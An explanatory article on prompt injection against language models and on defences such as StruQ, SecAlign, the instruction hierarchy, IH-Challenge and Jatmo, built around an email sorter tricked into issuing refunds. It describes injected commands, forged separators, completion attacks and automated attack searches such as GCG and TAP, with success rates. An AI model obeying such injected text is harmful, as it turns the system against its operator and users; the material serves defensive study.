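# Defending language models against prompt injection by fine-tuning and by restricting their outputs

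## What is prompt injection, and where can a developer act against it?

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that diverts the model from the task its developer set. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers build email filters, document summarisers and recruitment tools on such models by writing an instruction in plain English and attaching the material for the model to process. An outsider who wrote that material can put a command in it, and the model may follow that command instead of the developer's. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on these applications. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed this out in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not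 SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

Suppose a company runs a program that sorts customer emails. Its developer wrote one instruction, which asks the model to read an email and answer with one of four words: billing, technical, refund or spam. When an email arrives, the program pastes it below the instruction and sends the whole text to the model. Ordinary code then acts on the answer. Billing and technical emails go to two teams of staff, spam goes to a folder that nobody opens, and the label "refund" pays the customer back automatically, up to $50. One morning this email comes in:

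> Hello, my September invoice shows two charges for the same plan. Could you tell me what the second one is for? Thanks, Dana

The correct label for this email is "billing", and a staff member will look into it. But an attacker could add a sentence to the same email telling the sorting software to label it "refund". If the model complies, the program pays the refund. The attacker needs only the company's customer email address, not a password or access to its computers.

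Riley Goodside demonstrated the weakness in September 2022 on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to skip the translation and print a phrase he had chosen. The model printed the phrase, and did so again when he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day after the first demonstration, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) and argued that it was a security flaw in any product that builds its prompts by joining strings of text. Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment firm's GPT-3 bot post threats. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which appeared that November, was an early academic study of attacks that replace the model's goal or make it reveal the developer's instruction.

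Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database query by pasting a visitor's username into a line of code. If the username contains a database command, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the username to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the username as a command. Willison hoped at first for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

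### One sequence of tokens

The difficulty lies in how a model takes in text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The developer's instruction and Dana's email become one row of numbers. From that row the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

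p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the row, and runs the model again for the next.

This example uses invented numbers to show what an injected instruction does at this point. It assumes that each label is a single token and that every other token's logit is too low to matter.

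| Label | Logit, Dana's email | Probability | Logit, with the added sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 4 | 83% | 4 | 12% |
| refund | 2 | 11% | 6 | 87% |
| technical | 1 | 4% | 1 | 1% |
| spam | 0 | 2% | 0 | under 1% |

Only one logit has moved. Under softmax, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so "refund" went from about a seventh as likely as "billing" to about seven times as likely. The attacker only has to push one score above another, without erasing the developer's instruction or disabling anything. Inside the model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", and every token in the row, whoever wrote it, can influence every score.

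The email can influence the answer because it shares a row of numbers with the rest of the input. A sentence in the form of a command has so much influence because of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the logits favour the answers in the examples. After its first round of training, a model merely continues text in a plausible way. To make it useful, developers fine-tune it on many pairs of an instruction and a good response. Afterwards, text that reads like an instruction makes the logits favour a response that carries it out. If the examples never include a command that the model should ignore, the training does not teach it to take into account who is giving a command.

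Model vendors have since introduced role labels, which mark text as coming from the developer, the user or a document the program has fetched, and they train models to give the developer's text more weight than fetched documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides some evidence about why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, where the style of the text affected the classifier's results more than the labels did. For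 passages the model had written as private reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text.

Beyond the gardening conversation, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can operate tools) send out private data. They ranked the attempts by how strongly the model's internal state represented the injected text as more trusted than it was. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. In a separate test, rewriting injected text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which makes it unlikely that the link is a coincidence.

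Other researchers have tried to measure the missing boundary between instructions and data, or to build one. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal measure of this separation, and no model tested scored high on it. Rewording the prompt and fine-tuning either brought little improvement or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture instead. It applies a fixed rotation to the lists of numbers that represent data tokens inside the model, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. The paper reports better separation with no loss of performance. This design comes closer to Willison's two inputs than a role label does, but the model still has to learn how to use the difference, and the evidence that it learns this well enough consists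 of test scores.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the application and leaves text where it will be picked up. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and showed it working against Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. The text can be in a web page or in an email to an automated spam filter, an example the paper lists that is close to the email sorter. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV for the recruiter's model to find. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third route, through the model's training data or the document collection from which it retrieves. A more useful category for a developer is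 untrusted data, which is broader than any one route and covers any part of the input that someone other than the developer or the user may have written. In the email sorter, that is the whole email.

People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past the safety rules that a vendor has trained into the model. Willison (2024) complained of the confusion, and his test, preserved in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack is not prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by their victims. A jailbreaker is a user working against the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content, whereas an injection turns the system against its own user, for example by leaking files or sending emails. The distinction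 matters in practice because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does nothing for the email sorter. The word "refund" is harmless, and the program normally receives it several times a day.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester sends the sorter 200 emails with injected instructions and the sorter labels 14 of them "refund", the rate is 7%, provided that none of the 200 should have been labelled "refund" anyway. The rate applies only to the attacks and task tested. Nasr and colleagues warn that even their own results may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure.

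A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Willison (2022) argued in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* that a protection which works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who use email can send as many attempts as they like.

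Real attackers can revise their attacks instead of repeating them at random. A static attack is a text fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a text against the defended model, scores the result, keeps what worked and revises the text. Nasr and colleagues tested both kinds against two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt. One marks off part of the input with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Static attacks from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Across twelve published defences, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases, though the rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero.

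How far an attacker can adapt depends partly on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has the model's weights and can inspect its internal state, one who can send inputs and see the logits or probabilities, and one who sees only the final output. The customer writing to the email sorter sees even less, only whether the money arrives. This makes revising the attack slower, though a patient attacker could rehearse on a similar model first. An adaptive attack that succeeds shows that a defence is weak, but a defence that survives testing may still fail against other attackers or a larger budget.

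### Less likely, or less harmful

A developer can intervene at several points between the incoming email and the refund. Wang and colleagues group defences by whether they work on the text, change the model or control what the program does with the model's output. They tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Text-level defences include filters that search for suspicious phrases. David C advises being wary of these filters because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Defences that change the model and defences that control the use of its output serve different aims.

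A developer can first try to make diversion less likely by fine-tuning the model on examples in which the right response is to ignore an injected instruction, as the published training methods StruQ and SecAlign do. Nobody can list every email that a customer might write, or yet determine from a large model's weights how it will respond to all of them, so the developer tests a sample and reports an attack success rate. Three years after Goodside's demonstration, OpenAI had trained its own browsing agent to ignore malicious instructions, but its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (reprinted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

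The second aim is to limit what a diverted model can output. Interest in it has grown as the first has proved hard to achieve. David C thinks the best one can hope for is "reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks". Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, similarly urged security staff in June 2026 to go beyond prevention and constrain what an injected agent can do.

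A developer can prove that part of this aim is met, because ordinary code outside the model enforces the limits. Suppose the email program compares the model's answer with its four labels and sends anything else to a member of staff. Then no email can make the program act on a fifth answer, such as a web link or a stranger's bank details. The developer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code, and it holds even if the model is badly trained or the attacker fully controls it. The proof doesn't show which of the four labels the model will choose. "Refund" is one of them, so Dana's altered email can still get its $50, but the cap in the payment code prevents it from getting more.

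## How does training on examples of ignored instructions work?

Fine-tuning teaches a language model to follow instructions, and further fine-tuning can teach it to ignore some of them. The examples for this are easy to produce from a public instruction dataset, where an entry typically has an instruction, some data to apply it to, and a good response. For the email sorter, one entry would hold the developer's instruction, Dana's email and the response "billing". A short script takes an instruction from an unrelated entry, such as a request to name the capital of Peru, and adds it to the end of Dana's email without changing the response. The model then trains on this altered entry, in which the correct response ignores the request about Peru.

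Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the wanted response a low probability. If x is the whole input and y_w is the wanted response, the usual loss is

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where log is the natural logarithm and p(y_w | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response. For a response of several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. In the invented numbers for the email sorter, the attacker's added sentence brought "billing" down to just under 12%, which gives a loss of about 2.1. If training adjusts the weights until "billing" reaches 87%, the loss falls to about 0.14. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, because every example comes with a response to imitate.

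The question about Peru is an ordinary instruction, and in its own entry of the dataset the right response is to answer it. The model therefore cannot learn from the wording alone when to ignore it. It has to learn from the question's position, which here is inside the data, so the input has to show where the data begins and ends.

### Marking the data

*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) documents an early attempt, made on GPT-3 in 2022 and also described in a January 2023 blog post, *Securing Large Language Models*. The researchers put the user's text between an opening and a closing tag. They collected examples of translation, grammar correction, sentiment analysis and summarisation, added the tags and some injected instructions, and fine-tuned three of the smaller GPT-3 models on the results through OpenAI's public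 service. In their grammar example, the desired response corrects the whole passage and copies out the injected instruction as part of the text instead of following it.

They then tested the models with PromptInject, a collection of attacks that Perez and Ribeiro had released with their 2022 study. Before fine-tuning, attacks that replace the developer's goal succeeded 26% of the time on Ada, 31% on Babbage and 18% on Curie. After fine-tuning, they succeeded 0% of the time on all three models. These results are now dated, and they were narrow even at the time because the attacks were static and the researchers could not afford to fine-tune Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which followed 24% of the attacks without any defence. The paper's abstract gives 31% as the rate for GPT-3 models in general, but that is the rate for Babbage alone. The researchers also say that their experiments influenced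 several later defences.

The tags in this study were ordinary characters that anyone could type, and the paper describes no step that removes them from the user's text. In all the training examples, the text outside the tags comes from the developer and the right response obeys it. If an attacker can write a closing tag, the data appears to end early, and the attacker's next sentence has the same form as a developer's instruction. A well-trained model will then follow it, and more examples of the same kind would only strengthen the tendency to obey text outside the tags. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) draws the same conclusion for current models that use role labels, and treats correct labelling as a security requirement because training gives text under a privileged label more influence.

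### Separators that an outsider cannot write

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) solved the problem of forged separators with ordinary code. An application that uses StruQ supplies the instruction and the data as separate inputs. Software called the front-end first deletes any string in the data that would turn into a reserved token, which is an entry in the model's vocabulary that serves only as a separator. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one such string can join the two halves of another. It then combines the instruction and the data into one text for the model, with each under a heading made of reserved tokens.

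A developer can check this code and prove that no reserved token in the input came from the data. The proof covers only the separators, and the model's training determines whether it ignores an instruction inside correctly separated data.

The proof also doesn't stop attackers from typing text that resembles a separator. Chen and colleagues tried variants with different capitalization, missing punctuation, spelling mistakes and similar words. These look-alikes succeeded between 61% and 93% of the time against models without the defence, but at most 1% of the time against StruQ's models. The software that cuts text into tokens turns a look-alike into ordinary tokens, so the model receives different numbers from those of a real separator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with the real separators would work if the front-end did not filter them out.

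A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and earlier training has not shaped the list for a new reserved token. Chen and colleagues therefore copied each reserved token's initial numbers from its everyday counterpart, so the separator for instructions began with the representation of the word "instruction". Fine-tuning then made the two representations differ. Without this starting point, the fine-tuning was too short for the model to learn what the new tokens meant.

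The training set was a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. A script divided its entries as follows:

| Share of entries | What the script does to the data | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leaves it unchanged | Answer to the original instruction |
| 25% | Adds an instruction from another entry | Answer to the original instruction |
| 25% | Adds imitation separators, a false answer to the original instruction, and then an instruction from another entry | Answer to the original instruction |

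The examples in the last row imitate a completion attack, in which the attacker makes it look as if the model has already finished the developer's task and is receiving a new one. Entries without a data part stay unchanged in every group, so somewhat less than half of the final set contains an injected instruction. The examples without one keep the model useful for ordinary work.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on each kind of attacked example separately, using plain text separators and no front-end. The best of six hand-written attacks succeeded 41% of the time against a model with no defensive training. Adding plain instructions to the training data reduced this to 16%, and adding imitation completions reduced it to 3%. None of the attacks worked when the training data included both.

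The source of the injected instructions also seems to matter. BIPIA, a defence from 2023, also surrounds the data with special tokens and fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions between them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, from the security firm WithSecure, names BIPIA as a starting point for its experiments. BIPIA takes its injected instructions from a different source than its legitimate ones, whereas StruQ draws both from the same dataset. When Chen and colleagues reproduced BIPIA, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time on BIPIA's own test set, but an attack telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded 54% of the time on StruQ's. They suspect that the BIPIA model had partly learned to recognise injected instructions by their type instead of their position in the input. The two methods also differ in their clean examples,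 their front-end and the starting values of their new tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions' source.

StruQ's main results are from 2024, when Chen and colleagues applied the method to Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two openly available models with about seven billion weights each. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions before, so StruQ's examples were their first instruction training. The test used 208 tasks from another dataset, AlpacaFarm, each with an added command to print a fixed word. The strongest hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time against both undefended models. With StruQ, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against the Llama model or more than 2% against the Mistral model.

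Automated attacks succeeded more often. In Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes an injection, then uses the target's answer to write another, about 100 times per task. StruQ cut TAP's success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs access to the model's weights, which it uses to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's chosen output more likely. It queries the model some 256,000 times per task. StruQ cut GCG's success rate only from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues noticed that 68% of TAP's injections against the defended models were closely related in meaning to the developer's task. The injected instructions in StruQ's training examples are picked at random and are rarely related to the task.

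### Training against the unwanted answer

The supervised loss depends only on the probability of the wanted response, not on that of the response the attacker wants. This makes little difference for the email sorter, which has only four possible answers. Raising "billing" to 87% leaves at most 13% for "refund". But a model that writes 100 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 32,000 has more than 10^450 possible responses. Training can make a good summary more likely by taking probability from any of the others, and the response the attacker wants may lose very little.

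Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *SecAlign* and added the unwanted response to the training. Each example has one attacked input and two responses. If the input asks for a summary of an article that ends with the question about Peru, the wanted response is the summary and the unwanted response is "Lima". Both responses are already in the dataset, since "Lima" is the correct response in the entry that supplied the question, so a script can build the whole set by joining strings, without anyone writing attacks or judging answers. The script adds the injected instruction plainly in 90% of cases and as an imitation completion in the other 10%, and it skips entries that have no data part.

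One might simply train on the loss log p(y_l | x) − log p(y_w | x), where y_l is the unwanted response. This loss can fall without limit as the probability of y_l approaches zero, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which it led models to write incoherent text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, a method that developers already use to train models towards the responses people prefer. Its loss is

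L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of a response, so the training rewards raising the probability of the desired response relative to the undesired one. β sets how strongly these changes count, and SecAlign uses 0.1.

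Dana's altered email can serve as a worked case. Suppose that the frozen copy gives "billing" just under 12% and "refund" 87%. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. After some training, suppose that the logarithm is +2 for "billing" and −8 for "refund". "Billing" is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, at 87%, and "refund" is about 3,000 times less likely, at 0.03%. The loss is

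L = −log σ(0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−8)) = −log σ(1) ≈ 0.313

Most of the improvement comes from "refund", which contributes 0.8 of the total 1 inside the brackets. The remaining 13% of probability has gone to "technical" and "spam", because this loss compares only two responses and doesn't penalise other mistakes. As the gap widens, the slope of the loss with respect to the number inside the brackets falls, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at this point, so training gradually stops driving the probability of "refund" towards zero.

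Chen and colleagues measured the same effect on Llama-7B with full-length responses. StruQ lowered the average log probability of the unwanted response to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300, without affecting the wanted response. The training adjusted less than 0.5% of the weights and took about two hours for Llama-7B on four data-centre graphics processors. Chen and colleagues recommend starting from a model that its vendor has already trained to follow instructions.

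The 2025 version of the paper compares five models on the same 208 AlpacaFarm tasks. The automated attacks are GCG; AdvPrompter, which trains a second model to write the attacks; and NeuralExec, which searches for one piece of text that works across many tasks. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack in each group.

| Model | Hand-written attacks: undefended / StruQ / SecAlign | Automated attacks: undefended / StruQ / SecAlign |
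|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59% / 2% / 0% | 89% / 27% / 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 51% / 0% / 0% | 97% / 45% / 8% |
| Llama-7B | 75% / 0.5% / 0% | 97% / 60% / 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% / 4% / 0% | 95% / 41% / 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% / 0% / 0% | 98% / 43% / 9% |

An earlier version of the SecAlign paper reported a success rate of about 0% for the strongest attack on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The 2025 version repeats "around 0%" on its opening page, but its full results show 8% for the strongest attack, AdvPrompter, and 0% for GCG. The figure for SecAlign therefore depends on the version and the attack. The training examples contained no automated attacks, so the low rates show that the resistance extends beyond the attacks in the training set. However, attackers who later adapted their methods to such models did considerably better.

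The resistance also extended to other kinds of tasks. On InjecAgent, a test in which data from outside software contains instructions to use a harmful tool, the attack success rate on Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 76% to 0%. Chen and colleagues then varied the position of the injected instruction, using the roughly 9,100 examples that Zverev and colleagues had built to measure how well models separate instructions from data. SecAlign's model followed the injected instruction 6.5% of the time at the end of the data, 3.6% in the middle and 11% at the start, while the undefended model followed it 40% to 64% of the time. In training, the injected instruction had always come at the end, and Chen and colleagues suggest varying its position in future training sets. In 2025, four of the same researchers followed SecAlign with *Meta SecAlign*, which extends the approach to a model with 70 billion weights.

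### More than two levels of authority

StruQ and SecAlign divide the input into an instruction that the model should follow and data that it should not. A commercial chatbot receives more kinds of text, including the vendor's safety rules, instructions from a company that built a product on the model, a customer's request, and a web page returned by a search tool. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares the usual treatment of these texts to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that a model follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The original order put the vendor's system message first, the user's message second, and tool output last.

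OpenAI trained this order into GPT-3.5. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises the method as artificial examples of conflicting instructions, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Willison (2024) repeated his objection that partial protection is not enough and quoted the OpenAI paper's statement that its models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

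Outsiders could test the resulting model only through OpenAI's public service. In the SecAlign study, Chen and colleagues placed injected instructions in the output of a dummy tool, and GPT-4o mini followed 1% of them. They used only one kind of static attack, which tells the model to disregard what came before. Without the weights, they could not run GCG or similar searches, so the 1% is not comparable with SecAlign's results for automated attacks. Like StruQ's figures, it comes from a generation of models that has since been replaced.

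OpenAI has since added a level for the developer, between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the four-level rule in terms of sets. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let C_1, C_2, C_3 and C_4 be the sets of responses that satisfy the instructions of the system, the developer, the user and the tools. Going down the levels, the rule is

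B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if this intersection contains at least one response, and otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

Suppose the email sorter's developer asks for the label that fits the customer's problem, and Dana's altered email arrives as the output of a tool. Only "billing" satisfies the developer's instruction. The sentence injected into the email is an instruction to answer "refund". No response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the injected one. But if the developer had asked only for one of the four labels, "refund" would satisfy both instructions, and the rule would let the attacker choose the label. A developer who relies on the hierarchy therefore has to state the task precisely enough for an injected instruction to conflict with it. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore injected instructions whether or not they conflict with the developer's.

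*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proposes extending the order to five levels and using a version of the DPO loss that penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a more privileged level.

### Learning from scripts and a live attacker

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) announced IH-Challenge, a training set for the four-level rule. It is used for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to the same input, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to write example responses for the model to imitate, but the scores must be accurate, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed scoring method instead of doing the task.

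Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks that a short Python script can score. In one task, the model must not reveal a four-digit PIN, and the script searches the response for it. Others require a certain word or file format. In a task similar to the email sorter, the model gets a list of words that signal a rising, falling or flat market and must label a message by those words. The script applies the same list and compares the labels. The researchers tested each script on responses that should pass and ones that should fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

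The paper's appendix gives examples of scoring errors made by a language model used as a judge. In one, a model had to classify the mood of a message as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and an attacker asked it to capitalize the first letter of the label. The model answered "positive" in lower case, as its original instruction required, but the judge model still counted the attack as successful.

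The tasks are deliberately easy, so a model that fails one has probably mishandled the conflict between instructions rather than found the task too hard. The set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden. Refusing them counts as a failure, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything suspicious.

IH-Challenge also differs from StruQ and SecAlign in how it produces attacks. The ideal would be to train each version of the model on the attack that is worst for it. In symbols, the training would look for weights θ that achieve

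min_θ E[ max_x L(θ, x, y) ]

where the maximum runs over the attacked inputs x that an attacker could make from an ordinary example, y is the wanted behaviour, and E is the average over examples. Finding the maximum is expensive. GCG takes over half an hour per example, and Chen and colleagues estimated that using it inside SecAlign's training would take thousands of processor-hours even for a small dataset. StruQ and SecAlign make do with static attacks that a script prepares beforehand.

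Guo and colleagues replaced the search with a second language model that has no safety training. Each task has a privileged instruction and an empty slot for a less privileged message. The attacking model fills the slot, receives the current defended model's response and the script's score, and revises its message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The defended model then trains on the final message. The attacking model's weights never change, but its attacks become harder during training because it revises them against a steadily stronger defended model.

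The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The following scores give the share of cases in which the model followed the more privileged instruction or resisted the injection, so higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Conversations with conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
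| Conversations with conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |

The rise from 44% to 100% is the result that most directly measures resistance to prompt injection in agents. The internal test contains attacks that try to make an agent send malicious emails or take other harmful actions, and the training set has no tasks of this type. But the test is static, and OpenAI has not published it. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes malicious instructions in tool outputs, the gain was three percentage points. Training on conflicts in general also did not help equally at every boundary, since the score for conflicts between system and developer did not change.

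Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Besides their base pay, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task. The attackers broke GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of their assignments and GPT-5-Mini-R in 11.7%. Having the model also review its own response for violations reduced this to 7.1%. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R succeeded, but the attackers made 52 attempts per assignment on average. The tasks were also of types that the model had trained on, which should favour the defence.

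In a final experiment, the researchers froze GPT-5-Mini-R and instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against it, rewarding the attacker whenever the script recorded a violation. The attack success rate started low and rose during training. Adding the check on responses slowed the rise.

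## Is a model trained for a single task harder to hijack?

StruQ, SecAlign and IH-Challenge all produce models that follow some instructions and ignore others. A narrower approach produces a model that needs no written instructions when it is in use. The developer starts with a base model, which has gone through pretraining (the first round of training, on a very large body of text) but has not been trained to follow instructions. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of one task until it performs that task on whatever text it receives. In theory, the resulting model has not learned to follow instructions, including injected ones.

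Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, turned this idea into a procedure. An ordinary application computes M(P + D), where M is an instruction-following model, P is the developer's written instruction, D is the data, and + joins the two texts. A Jatmo application computes F(D), where F is a model that performs only the task described in P. The design imitates the standard protection against SQL injection by keeping the instruction and the untrusted data out of the same input. StruQ, which Chen and colleagues also applied to models without earlier instruction training, still places a written instruction in the input and trains the model to follow it.

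To build a Jatmo version of the email sorter, the company would collect a few hundred past emails. It would send each one with the written instruction to a teacher model, which is an existing model that follows instructions, and save the label it returns. It would then fine-tune the base model on the pairs of email and label, using the usual supervised loss. The teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, so the method assumes that the collected emails contain no attacks. If the emails come from its real inbox, the company would need to check them for attacks, or the teacher's mistakes will become training examples.

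Developers who lack example inputs can generate them. In Jatmo, GPT-4 writes ten examples from a description of the task, then writes hundreds more, each time using one of the ten as a guide. It then puts them all into the same format. Models fine-tuned with one real example and 800 synthetic ones reached 96% of the teacher's quality, compared with 98% for models fine-tuned with 400 real examples. When GPT-4 had no real example, its news articles were too generic, and the model trained on them did worse on real articles.

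### The original test

Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and OpenAI's davinci-002 as the base model, with at most 400 training examples per task. They took the ten injections from HackAPrompt, a public contest, that worked best against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and wrote three more for each task. Each injection was an instruction to print one fixed word and nothing else. They tested each injection at the start, at a random point in the middle, and at the end of every test input. The table shows the success rate of the best injection at each position.

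| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo: start / middle / end | Jatmo model: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 98% / 12% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 100% / 89% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | 98% / 93% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Translating English into French | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Summarising news | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% / 0% / 0% |
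| Detecting toxic comments | 89% / 84% / 85% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 99% / not tested / 100% | 0% / not tested / 0% |

On average, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo models' output was also within 2% of the teacher's quality on every task. This was a striking result in 2023, but the attacks were static, and the researchers had selected the contest injections for their effect on a different model.

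An attack also counted as successful only if the output consisted of the fixed word alone, and Piet and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to underestimate how often attacks succeed. When they read the news summariser's responses to 3,900 attacked inputs, they found four partial successes. In two, the model printed the word and then summarised the article. In the other two, it produced nonsense that included the word.

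### The HOUYI retest

Two years later, Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested the method with HOUYI, a framework for generating attacks. HOUYI builds each attack from an ordinary input for the task, a separator that makes the input appear to end, and a malicious instruction. A genetic algorithm then scores the attacks, recombines and alters the better ones, and repeats the process.

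The task was to summarise Amazon reviews of beauty products in groups of three. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries for 1,500 training examples. Suri and McCrae fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, and two versions of Qwen 1.5, with 4 billion and 0.5 billion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already followed instructions, on the same examples. They attacked each model with 72 injected instructions to end the summary with a particular word and 72 to give the current date.

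| Model | Added word | Date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion weights | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion weights | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some successful injections were plain commands to add or rewrite something, and others were in another language or a mixture of languages. Programming terms could also make a model abandon the summary and write irrelevant code, even when the attacker had not asked for that code.

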